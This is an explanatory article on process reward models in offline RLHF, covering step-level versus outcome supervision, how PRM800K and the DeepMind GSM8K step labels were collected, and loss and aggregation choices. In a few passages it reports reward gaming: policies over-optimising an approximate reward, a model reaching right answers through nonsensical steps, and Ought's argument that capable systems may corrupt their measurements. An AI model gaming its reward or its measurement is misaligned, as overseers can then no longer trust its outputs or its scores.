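# Learning reward models from human feedback on individual reasoning steps in offline RLHF

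## What step-level feedback is and what "offline" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Most RLHF collects one judgement per answer. When an answer is a chain of reasoning, people can instead judge each step, and a second model can learn from those judgements to score steps that nobody has read. In the offline version, people do all the judging first. Later stages, such as picking the best of several solutions or training the model that writes them, use only those judgements.

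Ordinary RLHF has three moves. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, then learns to predict those choices. The standard assumption is that the chance of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

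Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squashes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. In the third move the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, trains to score well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include this term because $r$ only approximates what people want, and training the model hard enough to maximize it produces answers that score well without being good.

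In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) identifies a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the field's main reference. In that paper, people chose between clips of an agent playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous.

### A written solution as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In each state the policy picks an action, which leads to a new state, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Ordinary RLHF, however, usually treats a complete answer as a single action with a single reward, as Lambert points out, so the run ends after one action.

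To use feedback on individual steps, we have to model a solution as a sequence of actions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) treats each line of a worked solution as one action. The state is the problem plus the lines so far, and each action appends a line to form the next state. A solution of $H$ steps is then a series of $H$ decisions, and $H$ is called the horizon.

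In one of their problems, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The first state is just the problem. A sensible first action is a line calculating that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. The second state is the problem with that line beneath it, and the second action multiplies 6 by two days to get 12. A last line gives the answer.

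Rewards can arrive after every line or only at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write the two kinds of stored record like this, with $s$ for states and $a$ for actions:

$$(s_1, a_1, r_1, \;\dots,\; s_H, a_H, r_H) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (s_1, a_1, \;\dots,\; s_H, a_H, R), \quad R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h$$

Adding up the step scores gives the total, but recovering the step scores from the total is harder, because any step could have caused a low total. In reinforcement learning, this is called the credit assignment problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024), an OpenAI study, argues that the problem is worst on hard questions, where nearly every solution the model writes contains a mistake, so learning that another solution is wrong provides little information.

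### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Process supervision is feedback on each reasoning step. Outcome supervision is feedback once per solution, usually on whether the final answer is right. In mathematics, outcome supervision needs no people, since a program can compare the answer with a key. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate process supervision, so they paid people to judge the steps.

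An answer key can give full marks to a solution whose reasoning makes no sense. Uesato and colleagues print a model's solution to the face-mask problem that ends in the correct answer, 12. The first line is fine. In the second, the model writes that Tyrion goes out "6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2. The model had been trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, so its reward did not depend on whether the sentences in between made sense. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a bad example, and the error is mild, because the arithmetic is exactly what a correct solution would contain. Still, the solution would confuse a pupil trying to learn from it.

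The notation above cannot represent such a case. If $R$ is the sum of the step rewards, a false line must lower the total, but under a real answer key it need not lower the score. This difference matters when a theorem about outcome supervision assumes the sum.

Uesato and colleagues measure this problem with trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They exclude solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to catch. Human raters have to find the wrong steps, and they disagree. For the type of model that produced the face-mask solution, average trace error was 19.8%, but it was 7.9% counting only errors that both raters marked and 31.7% counting errors that either rater marked. Because of this disagreement, small differences in trace error between two models mean little.

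Each kind of supervision has its own kind of reward model. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) trains on one label per solution and predicts whether the solution is right. Uesato and colleagues built both as language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after each line, which makes the contrast easy to see:

- The PRM's target after a line is whether the steps up to that point are correct, according to a human reader.
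- The ORM's target after a line is whether the finished solution reached the right answer, so every line of a solution gets the same label.

The PRM and ORM have conflicting targets on the second line of the face-mask solution. Under the instructions given to the human readers, a line that states something false is a mistake, so the PRM should learn "incorrect" there, while the ORM should learn "correct". Lambert writes that, in general, ORM training does not capture reasoning errors. An ORM can still score a half-finished solution, and its score then estimates the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from there.

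The names ORM and PRM can mislead a little. Lambert traces the ORM to a 2021 paper on grade-school mathematics by Cobbe and colleagues, who called their model a verifier; Uesato and colleagues introduced the term "outcome-supervised reward model" a year later. A PRM need not come from step labels, since one can try to infer step scores from totals alone. Jia and colleagues use the two terms for ways of fitting a reward model, whatever kind of feedback the data contain.

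The simplest use of either model is best-of-N. The policy generates N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem. They also used best-of-N to judge a reward model's quality, reasoning that a more reliable model will pick a correct solution more often.

### Where the distinction came from

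Both of these experimental papers cite *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation then working on AI for scientific literature review. Ought calls a system outcome-based to the extent that its builders tune it on its results, and process-based to the extent that they trust it because they understand and can defend what each part does. Engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope was process-based. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, so they relied on a plan and modules they understood well.

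The essay gives two reasons to prefer process. For some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or deciding policy, nobody could collect outcome data in time. Where an outcome measure exists, a capable system under enough pressure to raise it will eventually do so by the wrong means, including by corrupting the measurement. Ought also acknowledged counterevidence from computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training on outcomes replaced the structured systems both fields started with.

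Jonathan Uesato led experiments at DeepMind the same year, and to the team's knowledge theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction. They applied the idea much more narrowly than Ought, which had in mind whole systems built from parts with separate, understandable jobs. The DeepMind team kept one large network and gave feedback on the reasoning steps it wrote. They caution that these steps may not match the computation inside the network.

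Mathematics is also an odd place to test Ought's case. Ought's first argument concerns tasks without available outcomes, but in school mathematics outcomes are readily available. Its second concerns outcome measures that reward bad behaviour, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be less common in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Mathematics does allow a clean comparison, because a trained reader can mark steps right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues then repeated the comparison on harder problems, with a much larger set of human labels called PRM800K.

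### Three settings that share the word "offline"

In reinforcement learning generally, "offline" has a strict meaning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from a dataset that is collected once and does not change during training. The policy has no contact with its environment until training is over, so a robot learning offline cannot try a movement and see what happens. An online method updates the policy on data that the current policy has just gathered.

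Language models are different, and Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, explains why by separating the next state from the reward, both of which an environment supplies. For text, the next state is the text so far with the new words added, so a developer can sample as many new solutions as the computing budget allows. The reward is a person's opinion, which is expensive, so developers collect a stock of opinions and reuse it. In that sense, RLHF is an online problem that developers solve with offline labels.

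"Offline" can mean that no new human labels are added, or that no new text is added either. Papers on step-level feedback use the word, or could reasonably use it, for three different setups.

| Setting | Does the policy write new solutions? | Does the policy change? | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels for selection only | Yes | No | Human judgement of the new solutions; any signal back to the policy |
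| Fully offline training | Not during training | Yes | Any score, human or learned, for what the policy now writes |
| Training against a frozen reward model | Yes | Yes | Human judgement of the new solutions |

Lightman and colleagues provide the clearest example of using a PRM only to select solutions. They train the PRM on the stored labels and use it to rank solutions, all of which come from one fixed model at a given scale. They deliberately leave out reinforcement learning. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, classifies best-of-N as an inference method because the rewards steer the output without changing the model's parameters. Selection therefore does not improve the generator, and it cannot yield a good solution when all N are bad.

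Fully offline training meets Levine and colleagues' strict definition of offline. The simplest form is imitation. Uesato and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions that came with their dataset. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on stored pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Neither method uses anything the policy writes during training.

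That gap can cause many mistakes over a long sequence of steps. Sun cites a theorem by Ross and colleagues about a policy that copies optimal decisions from stored data and errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over $T$ steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake leads to a state missing from the data, where further mistakes are more likely. If the policy instead trains on states it reaches itself, and an expert supplies the right action in each, the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, with ten steps and an error rate of 0.01, the two bounds are 1 and 0.1 expected mistakes, respectively.

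The measured gap is smaller than such worst cases suggest. Lambert's chapter on DPO and related methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning on fresh samples, and that leading developers use them anyway because they are simple. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to coverage, meaning how well the stored data include the answers a better policy would give. These comparisons concern preferences between whole answers, so they are at most weak evidence about step labels.

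Most people use "RLHF" to mean training a policy against a frozen reward model. Song and colleagues call this online because the policy keeps generating new text, but it could also be called offline because the reward model gets no new human labels. In Uesato and colleagues' step-level version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked one, and this repeated until the solution reached an answer or 15 steps. They then trained the policy on the resulting solutions and began the next round with the same PRM.

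No one read the new lines during that training. The $T\varepsilon$ bound assumes an expert who labels the states the policy actually reaches. A frozen PRM only approximates that expert and was fitted to solutions from an earlier policy, so it must extrapolate more as training moves the policy further from those solutions.

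## How people label reasoning steps

A PRM learns to score steps from human judgements, so its scores depend on what the labellers saw and what they had to decide. To collect these judgements, researchers split solutions into steps, choose which solutions to show, ask the labellers a question and check the answers. The DeepMind dataset and OpenAI's PRM800K differ at most of these stages.

### Splitting solutions into steps

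Both teams counted one line as one step. The DeepMind problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose solutions already have one step per line. PRM800K uses MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and Lightman and colleagues had to train their model to write in this layout. They prompted it with a few examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the base model on them for one pass, aiming to teach it only the format.

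Models place line breaks inconsistently in their solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find errors, using 3,400 solutions from twelve different models. Some of these models split their work into fragments that made no sense alone, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

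Splitting a solution into steps badly can lead raters to mark errors that are not in the reasoning. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a rater marked a blank line just before the final answer as the first mistake, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

### Choosing which solutions people see

Expert time is scarce, so both teams chose which solutions to label instead of sampling them at random. Uesato and colleagues selected three solutions per problem, using only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. This focused labelling on hard problems while still giving a mix of good and bad solutions.

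Lightman and colleagues used active learning, in which the model under training helps to choose its training examples. They looked for solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Unless the answer checker has misgraded such a solution, the PRM must be mistaken about at least one step, so a human label on that step should be informative. Most of PRM800K came from ten rounds of this process. In each round, the team sampled new solutions, ranked them with the best PRM so far and sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to labellers. They retrained the PRM between rounds.

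To estimate how much active learning helped without paying people to label a second, randomly chosen dataset, the team used their finished large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on its labels. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team filled 80% of the training set with high-scoring solutions that reached a wrong answer, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained, right or wrong. They compared the trend lines with and without selection and estimated that selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

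In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) described the same result as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The two descriptions are compatible because accuracy rises slowly as labels accumulate, so even a modest gain in accuracy can require many more labels.

The 2.6 can't be read as a saving in human hours. A convincing mistake may take a person longer to find than an obvious one, and the experiment couldn't measure that difference because it used a PRM in place of people. The experiment also kept its selector fixed, whereas the real collection retrained its PRM between rounds. When Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selector in the small-scale setup, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining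 to help, but had no concrete evidence for it.

Another drawback of selecting wrong answers is that it mostly leaves out solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer key also misses. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts employed by Zheng and colleagues found a mistake in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

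### What the labeller has to decide

Uesato and colleagues showed each labeller the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first line containing a major mistake, if any. A line counts as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Under the second condition, a line can be a major mistake even if it states nothing false.

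A program then used that one mark to label every line. It labelled the lines before the mistake "correct", and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". After the team removed about 20% of the data, the training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Each solution's labels, about six on average, came from a single human decision, so the number of independent human judgements is closer to 1,560 than to 9,856.

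For PRM800K, labellers rated each step as positive, neutral or negative. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one approach. The DeepMind project provides some support for this worry. Uesato and colleagues at first also asked labellers to rewrite the mistaken step, but some of the rewrites stuck too closely to the reference solution even though the model was following a different, valid approach. The team stopped collecting corrections.

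On harder problems, however, labellers seem to need a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, which reduced both the speed and quality of their labelling. The team gave them reference solutions but still told them to check each of the model's steps individually.

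Lightman and colleagues describe the "neutral" label in PRM800K in two inconsistent ways. In the main text, it marks an ambiguous step, which may be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and differs from a positive step only in making no progress towards the solution. Anyone using the data has to decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad, and the first description gives some reason to count them as bad, while under the second they are harmless.

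The "negative" label also covers more than false steps. The appendix defines a correct step as negative if its computations are hard to verify, and the labellers' instructions set the limit at about 30 seconds of checking. A PRM trained on these labels therefore partly predicts whether people can check a step quickly.

### One labelled solution

In one example from the released PRM800K files, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, where 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's 16-line solution gives the answer 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000.

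- Line 1 restates the goal. The labeller rated it 0, for neutral.
- Line 2 proposes factoring both numbers into primes. It also got a 0.
- Line 3 gives the factorisation $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$. The labeller rated it −1, because that product is 320,000. The right factorisation is $2^6 \cdot 5^5$.

The labeller also rated four alternative versions of line 3. Three got a 0, and the fourth, which repeats the wrong factorisation, got a −1. The task ended there, after about 4.6 minutes, and lines 4 to 16 have no ratings.

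The two zeros fit the appendix's definition of neutral, because lines 1 and 2 aren't misleading but don't make progress yet. The record also shows that active learning did not always find convincing mistakes, since the PRM of the time had scored this solution at only about 0.01.

### Stopping at the first error

PRM800K adopted this rule only in its second phase. In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers rated several candidate continuations at every step and could write their own when all of them were bad. Lightman and colleagues found that this often led to long runs of neutral steps, and that labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, they generated whole solutions beforehand and stopped labelling each one at its first negative step.

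Stopping at the first error can save labellers a lot of work, because models tend to go wrong early. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors on GSM8K and MATH occur within the first four steps. Labellers also avoid having to decide whether later steps that build on the error count as correct, which is debatable. For example, a solution might wrongly find $x = 2$ instead of $x = 3$ and then do valid algebra with the 2.

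Another reason Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error was to compare step labels with outcome labels fairly. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, that every step is fine. For a wrong solution, an outcome label shows that a mistake exists, and step labels up to the first error add only its location. The human effort is also similar, because without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution would have to look for the first mistake too.

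The rule discards correct reasoning along with incorrect reasoning. In the example above, lines 4 to 13 correctly work out the prime factors of 20! without using the mistaken line 3, and line 14 correctly explains how to combine the two factorisations. Only lines 15 and 16 are wrong because of the error in line 3.

Labelling every line would keep that information. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, did this for 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, written by leading models of the time. They told their annotators to mark a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier one. Later steps that don't depend on the mistake can still count as correct. Applying the three sets of rules to the same solution gives quite different data:

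| Lines of the solution | Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K, second phase | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: goal and plan | Correct | Neutral | Correct |
| 3: wrong factorisation of 200,000 | Incorrect | Negative | Incorrect |
| 4–14: factors of 20!, and the method | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| 15–16: answer based on line 3 | Incorrect | No label | Incorrect |

The DeepMind labels for lines 4 to 14 make sense only if each label records whether the whole solution up to that point is correct. Someone who read them as judgements of individual lines would train a model to reject correct arithmetic. The same rule also gives no credit when a solution corrects an earlier mistake.

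Only 14.2% of PRM800K's solutions end in the right answer, yet 73.1% of its steps are correct. This is largely because labelling stops at the first mistake, so a wrong solution contributes all the correct steps before its mistake and none of the steps after it. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. They trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, after excluding labels used for quality control and labels on tasks that a labeller could not complete.

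### Quality control and disagreement

Most people who apply to label reasoning steps may not be good at it. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake. They required three right answers out of four, and admitted 21 of 91 candidates. Two people then labelled the same solution in 20% of the training problems. The team discarded the work of four annotators who agreed with other annotators less than 75% of the time, which removed 21% of the data.

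For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave prospective labellers a 30-question screening test and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They also hid 10 to 20 test problems in each round, removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality, and used the common mistakes to teach labellers.

After the DeepMind team's clean-up, pairs of annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.915, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the team had used the same solutions to decide which annotators to remove.

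Agreement was much weaker on solutions with a correct final answer, which the team used to measure trace error. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Putting in 0.87 and 0.34 gives a $p_e$ of about 0.80. Most of these solutions are fine, so two people who nearly always say "fine" will agree about 80% of the time without reading carefully.

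Uesato and colleagues think the difference arises because a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle. If so, human step labels are least reliable on flawed solutions with correct answers, where they would add the most information beyond a check of the final answer.

Harder problems bring more disagreement as well. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three of them agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three experts often differed:

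| Source of problems | First three experts agreed, solution has an error | First three experts agreed, solution has no error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns exists because experts who agree that a solution contains an error must also pick the same line. But both columns clearly decline from top to bottom. Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the task look easier than it is.

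### What it costs

Lightman said in his talk that collecting a million labels was "very expensive", without giving a figure. In the record above, seven ratings took 4.6 minutes, or about 40 seconds each. At that pace, 800,000 ratings would take around 9,000 hours, though one record is a weak basis for an estimate.

Olympiad proofs take far longer to label. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The total for 1,860 steps was more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. These times aren't directly comparable with PRM800K's, since much of the difference comes from harder problems, stricter rules and three rounds of review. The figures still suggest that human labelling on the scale of PRM800K would be hard to repeat for the mathematics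 that recent models attempt.

### Labels outside mathematics

In other fields, papers often describe their step labels as expert-guided, which can mean anything from experts labelling every step to experts checking a small sample. In two of the more detailed cases, language models did most of the labelling.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM to check notes written from doctor-patient conversations. Physicians helped define the steps and identify common types of error, such as invented symptoms or vague advice. Each medical problem in a note is one step, and so is each sentence about it, with extra steps for whether the note is complete. The labels were assigned automatically. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote faulty sentences, and a program swapped them into reference notes written by another Gemini model. Swapped-in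 sentences got a minus and original sentences got a plus. Physicians inspected the errors and, in a separate evaluation, compared whole notes, but they did not label the steps in the 9,680 training samples.

The resulting labels precisely locate the planted error. Otherwise, they are only as accurate as the reference notes, because any mistake already in a reference note is labeled with a plus.

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, used a similar approach for laboratory protocols, where a step might be to add a reagent or incubate a sample. Language models altered existing protocols and proposed labels for which steps were wrong. For protocols the team had collected, two people with biological expertise independently reviewed each sample without seeing the proposed labels. Samples derived from an existing dataset, SciRecipe, had no further human review. BioPRM's labels mark where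 a protocol goes wrong and do not automatically extend to later steps that depend on the error. Pandit and colleagues used the opposite rule for proofs.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) covers AI agents that analyse data. Here too, a language model assigned the final step labels. Experts verified the explanations of error types in the model's prompt. A manual check of 100 labels found 86% correct.

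*AgentProcessBench* (2026) is a human-labelled test set of AI agents using software tools. Two experts independently marked every step as correct, neutral or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767) and settled their differences by discussion. They could consult suggestions from language models but were told to verify each step themselves.

For *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators looked for the first error and recorded its cause. When they disagreed, each saw the others' reasons and could reply and revise over two rounds. The project discarded about 15% of its samples, half the rate that Zheng and colleagues reported for mathematics. The discussion may partly explain the lower rate, since annotators who have read each other's arguments no longer judge independently.

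## Fitting a reward model to step labels

A PRM usually starts as a language model that can already do some mathematics. It takes the problem followed by the worked solution as input and outputs a prediction at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues take that prediction right after the step's last token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). A language model processes text from left to right, so the prediction after step 3 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 3. One pass over the solution therefore scores every step.

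The DeepMind PRM predicts one of two tokens, "correct" or "incorrect". OpenAI's predicts one of three, for positive, neutral and negative. In both cases the label is a token, so ordinary language-model training code works. Other teams add a small layer, called a value head, that outputs one number per step. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a value head.

### The loss

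Let $p_t$ be the probability that the PRM gives to step $t$ being correct, and let $c_t$ be the human label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For a solution whose first error is at step $m$, the standard cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[c_t\log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the PRM gave to the label the human chose. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero. The sum stops at step $m$ because the labeller stopped there, and later steps are masked, meaning they contribute nothing to the loss. If the solution has no error, the sum runs over all its steps. The same definition of each term applies when there are three classes.

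Take a four-step solution with its first error in step 3:

| Step | Human label | PRM's probability of "correct" | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.9 | −log 0.9 = 0.105 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.8 | −log 0.8 = 0.223 |
| 3 | Incorrect | 0.3 | −log 0.7 = 0.357 |
| 4 | None | 0.6 | Masked |

The three terms add up to 0.685, and the loss is their average, 0.228. If the PRM had given step 3 a probability of 0.95, its term would be 3.00 and the loss would rise to 1.11.

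Under the DeepMind labelling rule, step 4 also counts as incorrect. With the same predictions, this adds a term of −log 0.4 = 0.916 to the loss and brings the average over four steps to 0.400.

### Training choices that mattered

Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates, which keep each update small, were important for stable training. They attributed this to the large change from predicting text to classifying steps. They trained every PRM for two epochs, or passes through the data. The second pass improved PRMs trained on the smaller datasets from early in the project. It helped less on larger datasets, but they kept it for consistency.

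Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels, so they started their PRM from an ORM already trained on 96 automatically labelled solutions per problem. They then trained it on the human labels at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a twentieth of the rate they used for the ORM. The loss still fluctuated, so they kept the checkpoint from the first 2,000 updates that did best on held-out data. Because the PRM started from an ORM, comparing the two measures what human step labels add to outcome training but can't show how well step labels work alone.

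The choice of starting model can matter more than any of this. Li and Li trained PRMs from two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model and used each to pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, the 500 test problems that OpenAI held out. The chosen solutions were correct for 47.6% of problems when the PRM started from the instruction-tuned version and 33.2% when it started from the version without instruction tuning. Few of the changes to the loss function described below make as much difference.

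### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.9 after step 3 could mean either of two things:

- **Conditional:** step 3 is correct with probability 0.9, given that steps 1 and 2 are. Call this $q_3$.
- **Cumulative:** steps 1, 2 and 3 are all correct with probability 0.9. Call this $S_3$.

The chain rule of probability connects them:

$$S_t = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_t$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct given that the earlier steps are correct. The whole solution is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The cumulative scores are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so the last score is already the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.531, which is too low because it counts step 1's probability three times and step 2's twice.

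The error can be much larger. If the only doubt in a four-step solution is whether step 1 reads the problem correctly, the conditional scores might be 0.6, 1, 1 and 1, and their product is 0.6. The cumulative scores would all be 0.6, and their product is 0.13.

The labelling rule determines which quantity a PRM learns. In Uesato and colleagues' data, each label covers all the steps so far, so their PRM learns the cumulative quantity. In PRM800K, every labelled step follows only steps that the labeller had accepted, so a PRM trained on it learns the conditional quantity, and its scores after an error are extrapolation. Both kinds of PRM output something like "correct" after each line, so anyone reusing a released PRM has to check whether and how steps after an error were labelled in its training data.

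Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, set out this distinction formally and build a training method on it, described below.

### From step scores to one solution score

Best-of-N needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues define it as the probability that every step is correct and compute it as the product of the step scores. They also tried the minimum, which scores a solution by its weakest step, and tested both rules with neutral steps counted as good and as bad. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the four combinations solved these shares of the test problems:

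| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The test had 500 problems, so the best and worst variants differ by four problems. That is too few to choose between them.

The product and the minimum of the step scores treat length differently. If each step scores 0.95 in a four-step solution and 0.98 in a twelve-step solution, the product ranks the shorter solution higher (0.81 versus 0.78), while the minimum ranks the longer one higher (0.98 versus 0.95).

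Lightman and colleagues describe the product of the step scores as slightly biased against long solutions. Whether this is a bias depends on how good the scores are. If they were exact conditional probabilities, a longer solution would have more places to go wrong, and splitting one line into two would leave the product unchanged. But a real PRM may give about 0.98 to any unremarkable line, however little it contains. A flawless solution of 30 such lines would then score only 0.55, and the same reasoning written in fewer lines would score higher.

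The minimum has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how many steps are doubtful. But it suits cumulative scores, because true cumulative probabilities never rise from one step to the next. The smallest is therefore the last, which is the probability that the whole solution is correct. In the three-step example, the cumulative probabilities are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so the minimum gives the correct value of 0.729.

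### Ranking the steps of a solution

Cross-entropy scores each step separately against its label. Li and Li argue that this ignores how the steps of a solution relate to each other, so they train their PRM to rank the steps. Their score $Q_t$ is the probability of reaching the right answer after step $t$, rescaled to range over all real numbers. They assume that a near-ideal solver usually continues correctly from a correct step, and is more likely to finish correctly from there than from a wrong step. Under these assumptions, the chance of success should rise with each correct step, fall with each wrong one, and be much higher after correct steps than after wrong ones.

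The loss they use in practice enforces most of that order:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{\exp(Q_{c_t})}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}\exp(Q_{c_q}) + \sum_{w\in W}\exp(Q_w+\zeta)}$$

$C$ is the list of correct steps, in order, and $W$ is the set of wrong ones. $Q_{c_0}$ is a starting value fixed at 0. Each fraction is large only if a correct step scores above the correct steps before it and well above every wrong step, with the margin over wrong steps set by $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 4$, a wrong step that scores 4 below a correct one is treated as tied with it.

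One of their examples shows the effect on a seven-step solution to $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$. Step 4 subtracts 11 from both sides and loses a minus sign. The cross-entropy PRM scores step 3 at 0.85 and the faulty step 4 at 0.63, and its scores decline gradually to 0.40 at the end. The ranking PRM's score drops from 0.48 at step 3 to 0.004 at step 4 and stays there. The ranking PRM locates the error far more sharply, but it scores all three correct steps below 0.5.

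In Li and Li's main result, replacing cross-entropy with a ranking loss raised accuracy on MATH500 from 39.8% to 51.4% when choosing among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This is their most favourable comparison and uses a margin of $\zeta = 2$. With $\zeta = 4$, accuracy was 47.8%. For solutions from a smaller model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, cross-entropy scored 42.0%, and the ranking loss scored 41.2% or 44.6% depending on the margin. Zhang and colleagues retrained both kinds of PRM on the same data and starting model, and found ranking ahead by about one point on MATH500 with 128 solutions. Both teams trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with rollout labels, so neither result shows how ranking would do on human labels.

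### Modelling the first error

Zhang and colleagues train a PRM to estimate the conditional quantity directly. In the notation above, their loss for a solution of $T$ steps with a right answer is

$$-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

and for a solution with a wrong answer, whose first error is at step $z$, it is

$$-\log\Big(1-\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t\Big) \;-\; \log\Big[(1-q_z)\prod_{t=1}^{z-1} q_t\Big]$$

The second part is the probability that the first error falls exactly at $z$. Expanding its logarithm gives the masked cross-entropy loss from the start of this section, summed instead of averaged, which equals 0.685 in the four-step example. Only the first part is new. It lowers the score of the whole solution when the answer is wrong, and it adds 0.139 to the loss in the example. A PRM trained on PRM800K with masking therefore already fits most of this objective.

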